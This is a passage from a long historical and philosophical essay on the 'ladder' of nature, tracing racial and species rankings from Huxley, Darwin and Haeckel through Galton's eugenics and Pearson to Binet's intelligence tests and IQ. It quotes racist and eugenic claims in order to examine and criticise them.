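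Huxley also says that once the legal barriers have gone, responsibility for any remaining inequality lies between nature and the freed man, and white people may "wash their hands" of it. But people who had just come out of slavery, mostly without land or schooling, did not have the same opportunities as their former owners. Grégoire had asked for a comparison in the same circumstances, and Huxley drew his conclusion before anyone had made one.

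Huxley applies the same reasoning to women. Even if the arguments for women's inferiority have some foundation, he says, they give no ground for refusing women an education or the same civil and political rights as men. If girls are naturally timid and excitable, he thinks it absurd to bring them up in a way that makes them more so. He adds that the average girl's mind differs less from the average boy's than one boy's does from another's. He would let women become merchants, barristers and politicians, though he expects the best men to beat them, partly because women bear the children. He says men have a duty to ensure "that injustice is not added to inequality".

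Under this principle, natural differences may lead to unequal results, but the law may not add to the inequality. Anyone who holds it should be prepared for results that differ from their predictions. Desmond reports in *Huxley and Racism* that Huxley's attitude to race softened over the years, and that his teaching changed too. The only woman in his first class for schoolteachers, held in South Kensington in 1871, came top. By the end of his career, women and men attended his classes in equal numbers.

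## The evolutionary ladder after Darwin

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) treats all living things as branches of one family tree, which shows how they are related without ranking them. Huxley went on ranking human races even while he was Darwin's best-known defender. Many of Darwin's other followers kept ranking too, and some presented the old order as a result of Darwin's theory.

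Before Darwin published, naturalists could already believe in evolution without giving up the ladder, or reject the ladder without believing in evolution. *Great Chain of Being* contrasts two French naturalists of the early nineteenth century. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that species change, and that a species threatened with extinction could save itself by moving one step up the chain, a more earthly version of Bonnet's rising animals. Georges Cuvier denied that one species turns into another, but he divided animals into vertebrates, molluscs, insects and "radiates" such as starfish, and thought these groups too different to rank.

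### Four species on one tree

The traditional ladder would put an octopus at the bottom, then a crow, a chimpanzee and a human. The table shows how the four are related, with rough dates.

| Species | When their last common ancestor lived |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee | about 6 million years ago |
| Crow and either of those two | about 320 million years ago |
| Octopus and any of the other three | nearly 600 million years ago |

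Humans, chimpanzees, crows and octopuses do not descend from one another. Chimpanzees are not early humans. The ancestor that the two species share was neither, and both lines have been changing for the six million years since. The ancestor that humans and octopuses share was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, so large brains evolved separately in the two lines. If octopuses became more intelligent over the next million years, they would not be evolving toward crows.

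The two branches at any fork in an evolutionary tree can be swapped without changing the relationships the tree shows. A tree of octopuses, crows, chimpanzees and humans has three forks, so there are eight equally correct ways to draw it. Humans are at one end of the row of species in only two of them. Another has the order octopus, human, chimpanzee, crow.

A biologist can still rank the four species by number of neurons, lifespan, or how well they open jars, but the ranking comes from the chosen measure, not from the evolutionary tree. Branching descent therefore removes one popular reason for believing the scale claim, that evolution has already put the species in order, but it doesn't refute the claim.

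### Darwin's note and Darwin's prediction

In a private notebook of 1837, Darwin wrote that it is "absurd to talk of one animal being higher than another". He added that people rank the animals with the best intellects highest, while a bee would no doubt rank animals by their instincts. He later read *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* (1844), a bestseller that the Edinburgh publisher Robert Chambers had written anonymously. Chambers claimed that the human brain passes before birth through the stages of a fish's, a reptile's and a mammal's, then through those of the "Negro, Malay, American, and Mongolian nations", and finally becomes Caucasian. Darwin wrote a note in his copy reminding himself never to use the words "higher" and "lower".

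Darwin didn't keep to it in the *Origin*. He refers to "the higher animals" in the closing lines, and elsewhere he says that later species have beaten earlier ones in the race for life and to that extent stand higher in the scale of nature. He meant that they competed more successfully, which is narrower than what Chambers meant, but readers who wanted an evolutionary ladder could find one in the book.

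*The Descent of Man* (1871) explains the wide gap between humans and apes, despite their common ancestry, by the extinction of the forms in between. Darwin expected the gap to grow. Within a few centuries, he predicted, "the civilised races of man will almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races", and the great apes would die out too. The gap would then lie between humans more civilised, he hoped, than Europeans were and some ape as low as a baboon, instead of between "the negro or Australian and the gorilla", where he placed it in his own time.

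This was a forecast, and Darwin didn't say that the civilised races had a right to do it. He hated slavery, and in Argentina in 1833 he had been horrified by an army's killing of native people. In the same book, he looks forward to sympathy extending to people of all races and to animals. But in this passage he treats living Africans and Aboriginal Australians as a rung next to the gorilla, which contradicts his own evolutionary tree, where all living humans are equally distant from gorillas. He also describes extermination as something races do to each other over centuries, as if it were a natural process for which nobody in particular was responsible.

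### Haeckel's trunk

Ernst Haeckel, a zoologist at Jena and Darwin's leading champion in Germany, often drew evolutionary trees. His most famous, from 1874, is a gnarled oak whose trunk rises from the simplest organisms through worms and early mammals to humans at the crown, with everything else on side branches. Even if all the relationships in such a drawing were right, it would still mislead by making the human lineage look like the main one. Every living species has a single line of ancestors going back to the first cells, so Haeckel could have drawn the trunk leading to crows instead.

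He also had a theory that favoured a single line. According to his "biogenetic law", an embryo repeats the history of its ancestors as it grows. A human embryo develops in one direction, towards a human, so anyone who reads evolution off it will see a history that was heading for us. An octopus embryo would give a history heading for octopuses. (The law is also badly exaggerated. Human embryos look like fish embryos at some stages, but never like adult fish.)

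According to *Great Chain of Being*, Haeckel saw evolution as stretching from the amoeba to the German nation, and he could count other races and even other political systems as primitive. His popular *Natural History of Creation* (1868) opened with a plate of twelve heads in a descending series, six human and six of apes and monkeys. With almost no human fossils to show, the first Darwinians used living peoples to fill the gap between Europeans and apes. This repeated the mistake of calling a chimpanzee an early human, because it treated Haeckel's contemporaries as earlier stages of evolution.

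### Rats, cats and monkeys in the laboratory

Psychologists who studied animals also adopted the ladder. In 1883 George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, published a chart that matched animals to human infants of different ages, with dogs and apes together at fifteen months. As late as 1965, the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that "as we ascend the phyletic scale", new ways of learning appear earlier for spatial problems than for visual ones. He had found that turtles learned as fish do when a problem was visual.

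William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this approach in 1969, arguing that fish, turtle, pigeon, rat and monkey don't form a line of descent. Turtles and pigeons belong to a different branch from rats, so a theory about how learning changed from pigeon to rat describes a step that no animal ever made. Dewey (2007) explains to students that no cat ever descended from a rat and that each species thinks in its own way, so it is a mistake to infer from the scale that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, or that a smart monkey might think like a dull human.

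The paper hurt comparative psychology. Tolman (1989) describes it as the culmination of mounting doubts, and says that two years later another author announced the "fall of comparative psychology." He also quotes an earlier critic's complaint that an American journal with "comparative" in its title had never published a really comparative paper.

Some psychologists defended the ladder against its critics. Greenberg, at Wichita State University, argued for a modified scala naturae, in which animals stand at different levels of organisation and evolution tends to bring improvement, shown by greater complexity. This avoids the mistake about ancestors, since two unrelated species can reach the same level separately. But evolution can also reduce complexity. Tapeworms have lost their guts, and many cave fish have lost their eyes. An animal's level describes how it is organised now, and doesn't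 show that its descendants will reach a higher one.

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, makes a more careful concession. He calls a structure "tower-like" if one mental mechanism always has to evolve before another and animals keep both. Every animal with the second would then have the first, much as every animal in Aristotle's scheme has the powers of a plant. Such nesting can exist on a branching tree, and which capacities nest is an empirical question. A tower would let us rank an animal with both mechanisms above one with only the first, but it wouldn't let us rank two animals that had each evolved a different mechanism after the first.

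Species on different branches of the tree can still be compared directly on a single capacity. A researcher can hide food under one of several cups in front of a crow and a chimpanzee, wait thirty seconds, and count how often each picks the right cup. That tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Changing the rule of a task halfway through tests flexibility. In 2014, a large collaboration led by Evan MacLean reported a comparison of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, an animal had to reach round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing straight at the food inside. Species with bigger brains generally did better, though in a later experiment ravens did about as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains.

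These comparisons are legitimate, and Hodos and Campbell's argument doesn't refute them. The comparisons produce a separate scale for each ability, and a bloodhound, for instance, outranks any human on the scale for smell. Combining the scales into one requires deciding how much each ability counts, as it did with Ruth and Colin's quiz.

### "Higher" and "lower" in the journals

Biologists themselves haven't quite dropped the ladder. In 2013 two biologists at the University of Padua published a count of its traces in 67,413 articles, which 16 leading scientific journals had printed between 2005 and 2010. They searched for "lower" or "higher" in front of fourteen words, such as "plants", "vertebrates" and "primates", and checked the sentences they found for other meanings. The phrases turned up in 1,287 articles, or 1.91 per cent. The rate was highest in *Molecular Biology and Evolution*,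 at 6.14 per cent, although specialists in evolution have the best reason to avoid such language. (They also compare distant species more often than most biologists do, and so have more chances to slip.)

It's hard to tell how far these phrases reflect a belief in rank. Botanists used them most, and "higher plants" is an old name for plants with vessels that carry water, so a botanist can use it out of habit, without thinking of rank. But the search would have missed an article that called a frog "primitive" or a human "more evolved".

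### The "Ascent of Man" experiments

Most people know evolution from a picture of figures walking in a row, from a stooped ape to an upright man. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) used a version of this picture with five silhouettes to measure how "evolved" people consider different groups. Participants rated the average member of each group on a slider from 0 (the ape) to 100 (the modern human). The instructions said that some people seem no different from lower animals, which might have encouraged low ratings, but 96 people who saw no instructions gave almost the same ratings.

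In the first study, 172 Americans gave Americans an average rating of 91.5. They rated Europeans, Japanese people and Australians about the same. The average was 88.4 for Chinese people, 83.7 for Mexican immigrants, 80.9 for Arabs and 77.6 for Muslims. Later studies focused on the difference between people's ratings of their own group and of one other group.

| Who gave the ratings | Number | Group rated | Average gap | Median gap |
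|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, within about two weeks of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings | 345 | Arabs | 15.6 | 0 |
| Americans, about six months after the bombings | 130 | Arabs | 10.6 | 0 |
| Britons, days after two Muslim men murdered a soldier in Woolwich, London | 128 | Muslims | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| Hungarians | 906 | Roma | 29.0 | 20 |

The median gap was zero, so at least half of those Americans rated Arabs no lower than Americans, and the average gap comes from the rest. In the Boston sample, a quarter of people left a gap of 25 points or more. Kteily says in Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* that these perceptions are "not limited to a fringe". That seems fair, though the Americans were paid volunteers from an online marketplace and may not be typical. The Hungarian sample was representative, and its median gap was 20 points.

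People who left bigger gaps also supported harsher treatment. In the Boston sample, the gap correlated at 0.47 with support for measures such as torture and targeting civilians to stop terrorism, and at 0.53 with agreement that Muslims should be wiped off the planet, although most people firmly rejected that statement. Hungarians who placed the Roma lower wanted to spend less on integrating them and were more willing to cut the number of Roma teachers. Most of these links held after Kteily and colleagues controlled for plain prejudice or a sense of threat, but in one American sample the link with support for torture and bombing did not.

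The gap also correlated with agreement that "superior groups should dominate inferior groups" (0.42 in the first study), a statement close to the precedence claim. But correlations can't show that people first judge a group to be less evolved and then decide it deserves worse. Hostility could easily come first, with the ranking as its excuse. The Boston figures suggest that order. The average gap was 10.8 two months before the bombings. It then rose, mostly because people rated Americans higher, but was back to about 10 six months after the bombings. Nobody had learned anything in between about Arabs' place in evolution, and the bombers weren't Arabs.

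Perhaps some people only used the slider as an insult. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues tested this in *Denying Humanity* by scanning people's brains while they rated groups. Brain responses during these ratings differed from those during ratings of dislike, which suggests that the two judgements are distinct, though a scan can't show whether anyone literally believes that Muslims have evolved less. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) used the measure with 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza. Each side placed the other far below itself, and to a similar degree, though the evolutionary tree doesn't rank either group above the other.

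### Intelligence and survival

The row of walking figures also implies that humans are a good outcome of evolution. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown this. Homo sapiens has existed for about 300,000 years, but horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million and cyanobacteria perhaps three billion, with nothing like general intelligence. Small size, a varied diet and the ability to find shelter helped species survive mass extinctions, but Klotz finds no sign that intelligence did. Humans have also invented several ways to wipe themselves out, most of them in the last century. Klotz concludes that general intelligence is an unproven strategy and perhaps a self-defeating one, and that even an artificial general intelligence with exactly the goals its makers intended would inherit the danger.

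The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a single species, Homo sapiens, against a whole group of species, most of them long extinct. A mammal species typically lasts something like a million years, and ours is too young to have fallen short of that. If Klotz wants to compare lineages instead, ours is exactly as old as the crabs', since both go back to the same first cells.

The great mass extinctions also provide little evidence, because no animal with general intelligence was alive during any of them. Klotz admits this. His evidence on brain size is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild, while large-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. But much of the present risk to mammals comes from human hunting and farming, which their ancestors didn't face.

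Klotz's argument that intelligence lets a species create its own dangers, such as nuclear weapons, is stronger. But a species can also ruin itself without intelligence, at least locally. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. The herd grew to about 6,000, ate most of the lichen and crashed to 42 within a few years. Klotz says the most compelling objection to his view is that only an intelligent species could push an asteroid off course.

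The modest version of his thesis holds, because three hundred thousand years is too short to prove that general intelligence lasts. The inference to AI is much weaker, because it assumes that the danger comes from general intelligence itself. Humans are the only example, so nobody can separate the effect of intelligence from that of rival states or anything else peculiar to humans.

Klotz distinguishes how long a species lasts from how much it matters morally. If longevity determined moral importance, cyanobacteria would rank highest, but nobody thinks we should remove other species to make room for them.

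## Galton's grades and the case for replacing the less able

The English scientist Francis Galton (1822–1911), a half-cousin of Darwin, wanted more able people to replace less able ones. He inherited enough money to travel in southern Africa and then study whatever interested him, including weather maps, fingerprints and heredity. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, but his argument for it comes from an earlier book, in which he sorted people into lettered grades of ability and estimated how many people in a nation belong to each grade.

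### Eminence and family trees

Galton had no mental tests, so he relied on fame. His argument in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) starts from the claim that "high reputation is a pretty accurate test of high ability". He called a man eminent if he had reached a position that only about 250 people in a million reach, or one in 4,000. He looked up the relatives of English judges and statesmen, of famous commanders, writers, scientists and artists, and of oarsmen and wrestlers. Eminent men had far more eminent relatives than expected by chance, and close relatives were eminent more often than distant ones. Galton concluded that people inherit ability much as racehorses inherit speed, and that several generations of "judicious marriages" could produce a highly gifted race.

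Besides any ability he inherits, a judge's son gets a good school, a well-known surname and a father who knows the solicitors who hand out work. A family tree can't separate these advantages from heredity. Galton saw the difficulty and offered two replies. First, popes used to promote their nephews, who had the same help as a great man's sons, yet he found those nephews undistinguished. Second, he observed that education reached more people in the United States than in England, but that America had not produced more great writers. These were sensible ideas for a test, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the Italian families with special care, and a country can have more schools than England but fewer publishers and rich patrons.

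Galton's definition of ability also made its link with fame hard to disprove. He defined natural ability as the mixture of intellect, eagerness and capacity for hard work that leads a person to a reputation. A brilliant man without ambition would rank low. The grades therefore measure something broader than intelligence and fairly close to worldly success.

### Moving the average

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet had shown that soldiers' chest measurements roughly follow the normal curve, with most men near the average and fewer towards either extreme. Galton assumed that ability follows the same curve. He divided the upper half into seven grades of equal width, from A just above the average to G, with X for anyone higher still, and did the same for the lower half. He chose the width so that grades F and above contained 248 people per million, about the number he counted as eminent.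 Each grade spans roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation, or ten points on a modern IQ test.

The table in *Hereditary Genius* puts 15,696 people per million in grade D, 2,423 in E, 233 in F, 14 in G and one above G. Suppose a second nation has a distribution of the same shape but an average one grade higher. Someone who ranks as an E there would rank as an F in England, so the second nation has 2,423 people per million at the English F level, compared with 233 in England. The other grades shift in the same way.

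| Ability, by English standards | English average | Average one grade higher | Average two grades higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 233 | 2,423 | 15,696 |
| G | 14 | 233 | 2,423 |
| Above G | 1 | 15 | 248 |
| F or above | 248 | 2,671 | 18,367 |

The numbers are people per million. Raising the average by one grade makes eminent ability about eleven times as common, and raising it by two makes it 74 times as common. The effect is larger at higher grades. Galton calculated that his country had six men between thirty and eighty above grade G, but would have 82 if its average rose one grade and 1,355 if it rose two.

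Galton's arithmetic is sound, and for anything that follows a normal curve, a modest difference between two averages can make a huge difference in the numbers at the extremes. But he was wrong to say that his numbers depended on "no uncertain hypothesis". He calculated the number of people in each grade from a curve he had assumed, without measuring anyone's ability. He also had to assume that reputation tracks ability and that lack of opportunity seldom keeps an able man from fame. When he compared races, he also assumed that ability varies by the same amount within each race, which he conceded could not be strictly true.

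### Athenians, English and Africans

In "The Comparative Worth of Different Races", a chapter of *Hereditary Genius*, Galton runs the calculation backwards, inferring a group's average from the outstanding people it has produced. Theories of Race's *Francis Galton* reprints most of the chapter.

Galton placed Black people about two grades below the English. He wrote that a fair comparison would require Black Americans to have lived without "social disabilities", so he used rougher evidence. He judged that Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, would rank only as an F among the English, and that the race had very rarely produced such a man. He thought other successful Black people fell short of their English counterparts by a similar amount. He told stories about the stupidity of servants, some from his own travels. He also reported that white travellers seldom met an African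 chief whom they felt to be the better man. From this he estimated a gap of three grades and attributed one to the chief's education and two to nature, without explaining the division. White observers, often Galton himself, made all these judgements. He put Aboriginal Australians at least one grade lower still, but said he had too little data to present to the reader.

Galton ranked the ancient Athenians highest of all, and Lowland Scots a fraction of a grade above the ordinary English. He listed fourteen illustrious Athenians from the century between 530 and 430 BCE, including Pericles, Socrates, Sophocles and the sculptor Phidias. Attica, the territory of Athens, had about 90,000 free-born inhabitants at a time, so he estimated 270,000 over the century. Half were male, and half of those lived past 26, which leaves 67,500 men. Fourteen out of 67,500 is one in 4,822, close to the frequency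 of grade F. But Galton judged that even the lesser men on the list would rank about two grades above F in England. He concluded that the average Athenian was nearly two grades above the average Englishman, "about as much as our race is above that of the African negro".

Galton counted fairly carefully, but he based the two grades on his opinion of how Sophocles or Pericles compared with famous Englishmen. Even his admirer and biographer, the statistician Karl Pearson, asked who could tell whether Raphael or Phidias was the greater artist. Rood (2026), in *Francis Galton and William Bateson on Classical Athens*, thinks Pearson's criticisms have some force and adds that Aristotle and other foreigners did well in Athens, which suggests that the city helped make its great men.

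Galton also left out Attica's 40,000 resident foreigners and 400,000 slaves. If he had counted them, the fourteen would have been about one in 28,000, and the Athenian lead would have shrunk by roughly two-thirds of a grade. If he ignored the slaves because a slave had no chance to become a general or a playwright, he was conceding that opportunity matters. A reviewer in the *Pall Mall Gazette* complained in 1870 that he had overlooked most of the population. Galton reportedly replied that the lead should have been one and a half grades, though Rood couldn't find the letter.

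### The same principle applied to the English

Galton called the disappearance of the Athenians "a severe misfortune to humanity". He thought that if they had multiplied and spread over large countries, "displacing inferior populations", they would have benefited civilisation more than anyone could imagine. In his view, those inferior populations included the ancestors of the Victorian English. His premises therefore imply that an Athenian fleet would have done the world a great service by settling Britain and leaving the natives, including Galton's own ancestors, without descendants.

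Galton recommended that the English raise their own average by a grade or two through well-chosen marriages. For Africans, he proposed in an 1873 letter to *The Times* that Britain encourage Chinese people to settle on the coast of East Africa, expecting their descendants to supplant the people who lived there. By his own estimate, the English were as far below the Athenians as Africans were below the English, so the size of the gap can't explain why he treated the two cases so differently. If a gap that size justified replacing Africans, he would also have had to consider replacing the English with Athenians, had any survived, though he didn't draw this conclusion explicitly.

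Galton says that he is comparing races only in the qualities that produce judges, statesmen, commanders, artists and the like, so "worth" in the chapter's title means usefulness to civilisation. He wanted more of it because he thought modern society had become too complicated for the statesmen and workmen who had to run it. Someone could accept this and still think that a dull family's hopes of grandchildren matter as much as anyone's. Galton counts the gifted people a country would gain but not what the displaced would lose. He knew that native peoples had vanished from large parts of the Americas and Australia, but he blamed this less on the pressure of a stronger race than on a civilisation "they were incapable of supporting". Like Darwin two years later, he described extermination as if nobody had carried it out.

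### Eugenics as replacement

Galton first defined eugenics in his 1883 book, *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Origins of Eugenics* quotes his definition of it as "the science of improving stock", which covers every influence that gives "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of quickly prevailing over the less suitable. In a passage that The Victorian Web reproduces, Galton says he wants to learn how far history shows that "supplanting inefficient human stock by better strains" is feasible, and whether people might have a duty to attempt it. He thought evolution would produce the same result anyway, but more slowly and with more distress. He described the most merciful form of eugenics as favouring superior strains or races until their descendants "outnumber and gradually replace" the old ones.

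Galton's programme didn't require the able to rule or own anyone. The less able could live in comfort, with the same vote and wages as before, provided they had fewer children. In some ways this was gentler than slavery. Aristotle and Sepúlveda, however, had at least felt obliged to argue that subjection was good for the people subjected. Galton could say that a slow replacement was kinder than a violent one, but not that the replaced families would share in the brilliant society that followed, because they would have no descendants living in it.

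Galton generally preferred to encourage births among people he considered useful, according to Contested Histories' *UCL Eugenics Investigation* (2022), while others, such as the birth-control campaigner Marie Stopes, called for sterilisation. But in his 1908 memoirs he wanted "stern compulsion" to stop some people, including habitual criminals and paupers, from having children freely. He hoped to rely heavily on custom, whereas American states and Nazi Germany later used the law. In a 1905 lecture he reviewed the marriage rules of many societies and suggested that people might one day loathe a non-eugenic marriage as much as one between brother and sister.

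Someone still has to say which strains are better. In *Eugenics*, Galton (1904) tries to define the "good" in the word "eugenics" without settling any moral disputes. He imagines the animals in a zoo discussing the question at night. He says they would never agree on a moral code, but they would all rather be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and well fitted than ill fitted for their part in life. That seems true, but it doesn't support replacing the less able, because a hedgehog can want to be healthy without wanting leopards to take its place.

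Galton's later research also made the plan look slower than his comparison with horse-breeding had suggested. His experiments with sweet peas and records of human families showed that the children of exceptional parents are, on average, less exceptional. For height, children were on average about two-thirds as far from the population mean as their parents. If ability behaved the same way, parents three grades above the mean would have children about two grades above it. Selection could still raise the average, but each generation would lose part of its parents' advantage.

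### Pearson's struggle between nations

In November 1900, during the Boer War, Karl Pearson gave a lecture in Newcastle that extended the argument from families to nations. In *National Life From the Standpoint of Science*, Pearson (1900) claims that history shows only one way a high civilisation has arisen, through "the struggle of race with race" and the survival of the fitter. He claims that no amount of education will change "bad stock" at home, and he takes the same view of what he calls the lower races.

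Pearson explicitly preferred replacing other peoples to ruling them. He argued that when white settlers live among people they consider inferior, the two groups sink into the positions of master and servant, or even slave-owner and slave, which demoralises both. He thought it healthier for the settlers to drive the other people out completely, as they had largely done in North America. Like Huxley, he objected to slavery partly because of its effect on the master, but his alternative was worse for the slave.

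He expected a different kind of contest between civilised nations. *National Life* (1901), a comment on the lecture in New Zealand's Gisborne Times, describes this contest as a struggle for trade routes, markets and outlets for surplus goods and population.

Pearson claimed that African peoples had fought each other for thousands of years without producing a civilisation comparable to Europe's. He overlooked Mali, Aksum and Great Zimbabwe. He meant the example to show that the stock was poor, but it also undermines his argument by implying that struggle alone doesn't produce civilisation. His principle had an awkward consequence for his audience, as Galton's had. If Germany or the United States took Britain's markets, then by Pearson's reasoning the fitter nation would have won and civilisation would have advanced, yet he gave the lecture because he wanted Britain to avoid that result.

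### Circumstances, and who decides

The Swiss botanist Alphonse de Candolle, the son of a famous botanist, published the most substantial early reply to Galton in 1873. He counted, by country, the foreign scientists elected to Europe's leading academies over two centuries, and found that Switzerland had far more than its share. Candolle accepted that heredity played some part, but he drew attention to leisure, good schools, libraries and the freedom to publish unwelcome opinions. For example, his own city, Geneva, produced hardly any notable scientists for most of the two centuries when a strict Calvinist clergy dominated it, but a remarkable number after the clergy's grip loosened in the early eighteenth century. Heredity can't easily explain so quick a change, since many of the same families lived there before and after. The same reasoning applies to Athens, whose great century lasted only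 about three generations.

Galton answered by sending a long questionnaire to English men of science and published the results in 1874, with the phrase "nature and nurture" in the subtitle. The survey didn't settle the matter, because studying people who had succeeded couldn't show what became of equally gifted people who never had the chance. The American sociologist Charles Cooley made this point in *Genius, Fame and the Comparison of Races* (1897). He asks whether reputation is a fair test of natural ability, and argues that a child who goes hungry, starts work early and never learns to read will not become a famous author, however gifted. The physician Max Nordau, commenting on Galton's 1905 lecture, wrote that if Hercules married Juno and they were put in a slum, their children would be stunted and rickety. Rood also quotes the historian Alfred Zimmern, who in 1911 accepted Galton's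 high opinion of the Athenians but thought the Parthenon sculptures owed as much to a society that knew how to make use of Phidias as to Phidias himself.

These critics dispute the evidence for inherited rank. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, had reviewed *Hereditary Genius* favourably in *Nature*, and his later objection was about who should decide. In an 1890 essay he argued that society was too unequal for anyone to tell who the fittest were, and that reform had to come first. Once women could support themselves, he expected them to refuse idle or vicious husbands, and no official would need to choose for them. In a 1912 interview he called eugenics "the meddlesome interference of an arrogant, scientific priestcraft". Wallace may have been too optimistic about women's choices, but under his plan each woman decides only about her own marriage.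 A person can accept everything Galton wrote about heredity and still agree with Wallace, because knowing who is abler doesn't give anyone authority over other people's families.

### The inquiry at University College London

When Galton died in 1911, he left University College London (UCL) about £40,000 to pay for a professorship of eugenics. Pearson was the first to hold it. In 2018 UCL set up an inquiry into its history of eugenics, after it emerged that an honorary lecturer had been running a private conference there on race and intelligence. Iyiola Solanke, a law professor at Leeds, led the inquiry, which reported in February 2020.

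According to a Students' Union UCL summary of the report, Galton used his belief in inherited intelligence to argue for a hierarchy of races, and wrote with contempt about the working class and disabled people. The report recommended that UCL apologise, rename rooms and buildings that honoured eugenicists, and teach the history to its students. UCL removed Galton's and Pearson's names. In January 2021, it formally apologised for helping to develop, spread and legitimise eugenics (Sample Space, 2021).

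Some people opposed removing the names. Subhadra Das, who looked after the university's collections, had warned that without Galton's name on the lecture theatre there would be "nothing to talk about". The Royal Statistical Society's Deborah Ashby wrote to Solanke to oppose a "blanket condemnation of the whole man", citing the science that came out of his work.

Ten of the inquiry's sixteen members refused to sign its report and published their own recommendations, which included signs explaining the renaming and a plan for each department to examine its part in eugenics. One of the ten, the historian Joe Cain, thought the report made Galton the only villain and let others off. Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists* (2020) quotes an online post in which he also wrote that the inquiry, by concentrating on race, had missed the people whom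 most eugenic research and campaigning targeted, including poor European migrants to England and people with disabilities.

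## Intelligence tests in American sterilisation and immigration law

Galton measured ability by fame, which doesn't work for children. He also tried to measure intelligence through the senses, because he expected people with finer senses to be more intelligent (Minton, 1998). The French psychologist Alfred Binet disagreed, and pointed out that Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. In 1905 he and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published the first modern intelligence test, which mainly tested judgement. Within twenty years, American officials were using versions of it to help decide who could enter the country and who could have children.

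### Binet and Simon's thirty tests

After France made primary school compulsory, its education ministry set up a commission in 1904 on children who couldn't keep up. Special classes would need a way to choose pupils, and Binet, a member of the commission, distrusted the existing methods. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, complains that doctors listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. Parents who wanted a child to stay in an ordinary school would insist that he understood everything, while those who wanted free board and lodging for him might coach him to seem slow. Binet also warned teachers not to treat a child as abnormal because they disliked his character. A standard examination would give children some protection from these errors and deceptions.

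The examination had thirty tests, roughly in order of difficulty, and Binet thought it should take no more than twenty minutes.

| Test | What the child has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a lighted match with the eyes |
| 4 | Tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood |
| 11 | Repeat three digits |
| 16 | Say how paper differs from cardboard |
| 22 | Put five boxes that look the same in order of weight |
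| 26 | Make one sentence out of "Paris", "river" and "fortune" |
| 28 | Work out the time if the hands of a clock at twenty past six changed places |
| 30 | Explain the difference between esteem and affection |

Binet used trick questions because he thought absurd answers revealed more than ignorance did. An examiner would show a child a picture and ask "Where is the patapoum?" (a nonsense word). Some children obediently pointed at something. Binet was pleased when a child said "I do not know", since he took admitting ignorance as a sign of judgement.

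Binet's tests still depended partly on what children had learned, although he believed he had removed the effects of schooling because nobody had to read or write. A child had to know how to tell the time to work out what a clock would show with its hands swapped. Children's experience outside school also varied, and Binet himself had met ten-year-old Parisians who had never seen the Seine. He did tell examiners to make sure a child knew what a butterfly was before asking how it differed from a fly.

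Binet wrote that intellectual qualities can't be measured like lengths, because nobody can lay one on top of another. His scale put children in order, and he treated that order as a measurement only for practical purposes. He described a girl whose memory was much better than his own but whom he still classed as an "imbecile", then a clinical term. He also refused to make any prediction and left open whether a child's backwardness was curable.

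The two men presented the test at a psychology congress in Rome in 1905. DicoPolHiS's *Intelligence test*, an entry in a French dictionary of the politics of health, describes measuring intelligence as both scientific and political from the start. For Binet, the politics concerned places in schools.

### Mental age and IQ

In 1908 Binet and Simon grouped their tests by age. They put a test in the group for seven-year-olds if most normal seven-year-olds could pass it and most younger children couldn't. An examiner could then report a child's result as the age at which an average child does equally well, which psychologists came to call mental age. In the 1911 version almost every age had five tests, and each test a child passed counted for a fifth of a year.

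If a ten-year-old boy passes all the tests up to age seven, four of the five for age eight and one of the five for age nine, his mental age is 7 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 8. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by real age, because being two years behind matters more at five than at fifteen. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, multiplied the result by 100 and called it the intelligence quotient, or IQ. The boy's IQ is 8 ÷ 10 × 100 = 80.

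Dividing mental age by actual age doesn't work for adults, because their scores stop rising while their age keeps increasing, so modern tests compare people with others of their own age. The average score is set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. About two people in a hundred score 70 or less. An IQ therefore gives someone's rank among people of the same age, not an amount of intelligence. Binet described his own scale similarly.

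Binet never used IQ. In a 1909 book for parents and teachers, he called some philosophers' view that intelligence is a fixed quantity "brutal pessimism". Children in special classes practised exercises to strengthen their attention, such as holding still like statues. He may have expected too much of these exercises, but he treated a low score as a reason to teach a child differently. He died in 1911 with little recognition at home. According to his biographer, Wolf (1973), he never became a professor in France, and it was 1971 before he and Simon got a plaque on the Paris school where he had his laboratory.

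### What Goddard and Terman added

The test was much more successful in America. Henry Goddard, who directed research at a school for people with intellectual disabilities in Vineland, New Jersey, took it up in 1908. Elizabeth Kite, a member of his staff, translated the Binet and Simon papers collected in *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916). Her translation of Binet's 1905 article uses the word "moron", which Goddard didn't coin until 1910.

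Goddard took the word "moron" from the Greek for "foolish" and used it for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. "Imbeciles" had a mental age of three to seven, and "idiots" a lower one. "Feeble-minded" covered all three groups. Goddard worried most about "morons" because they looked like everyone else and might marry and have children before anybody noticed. He thought that only a trained examiner could reliably identify them, and many of these examiners came from Vineland.

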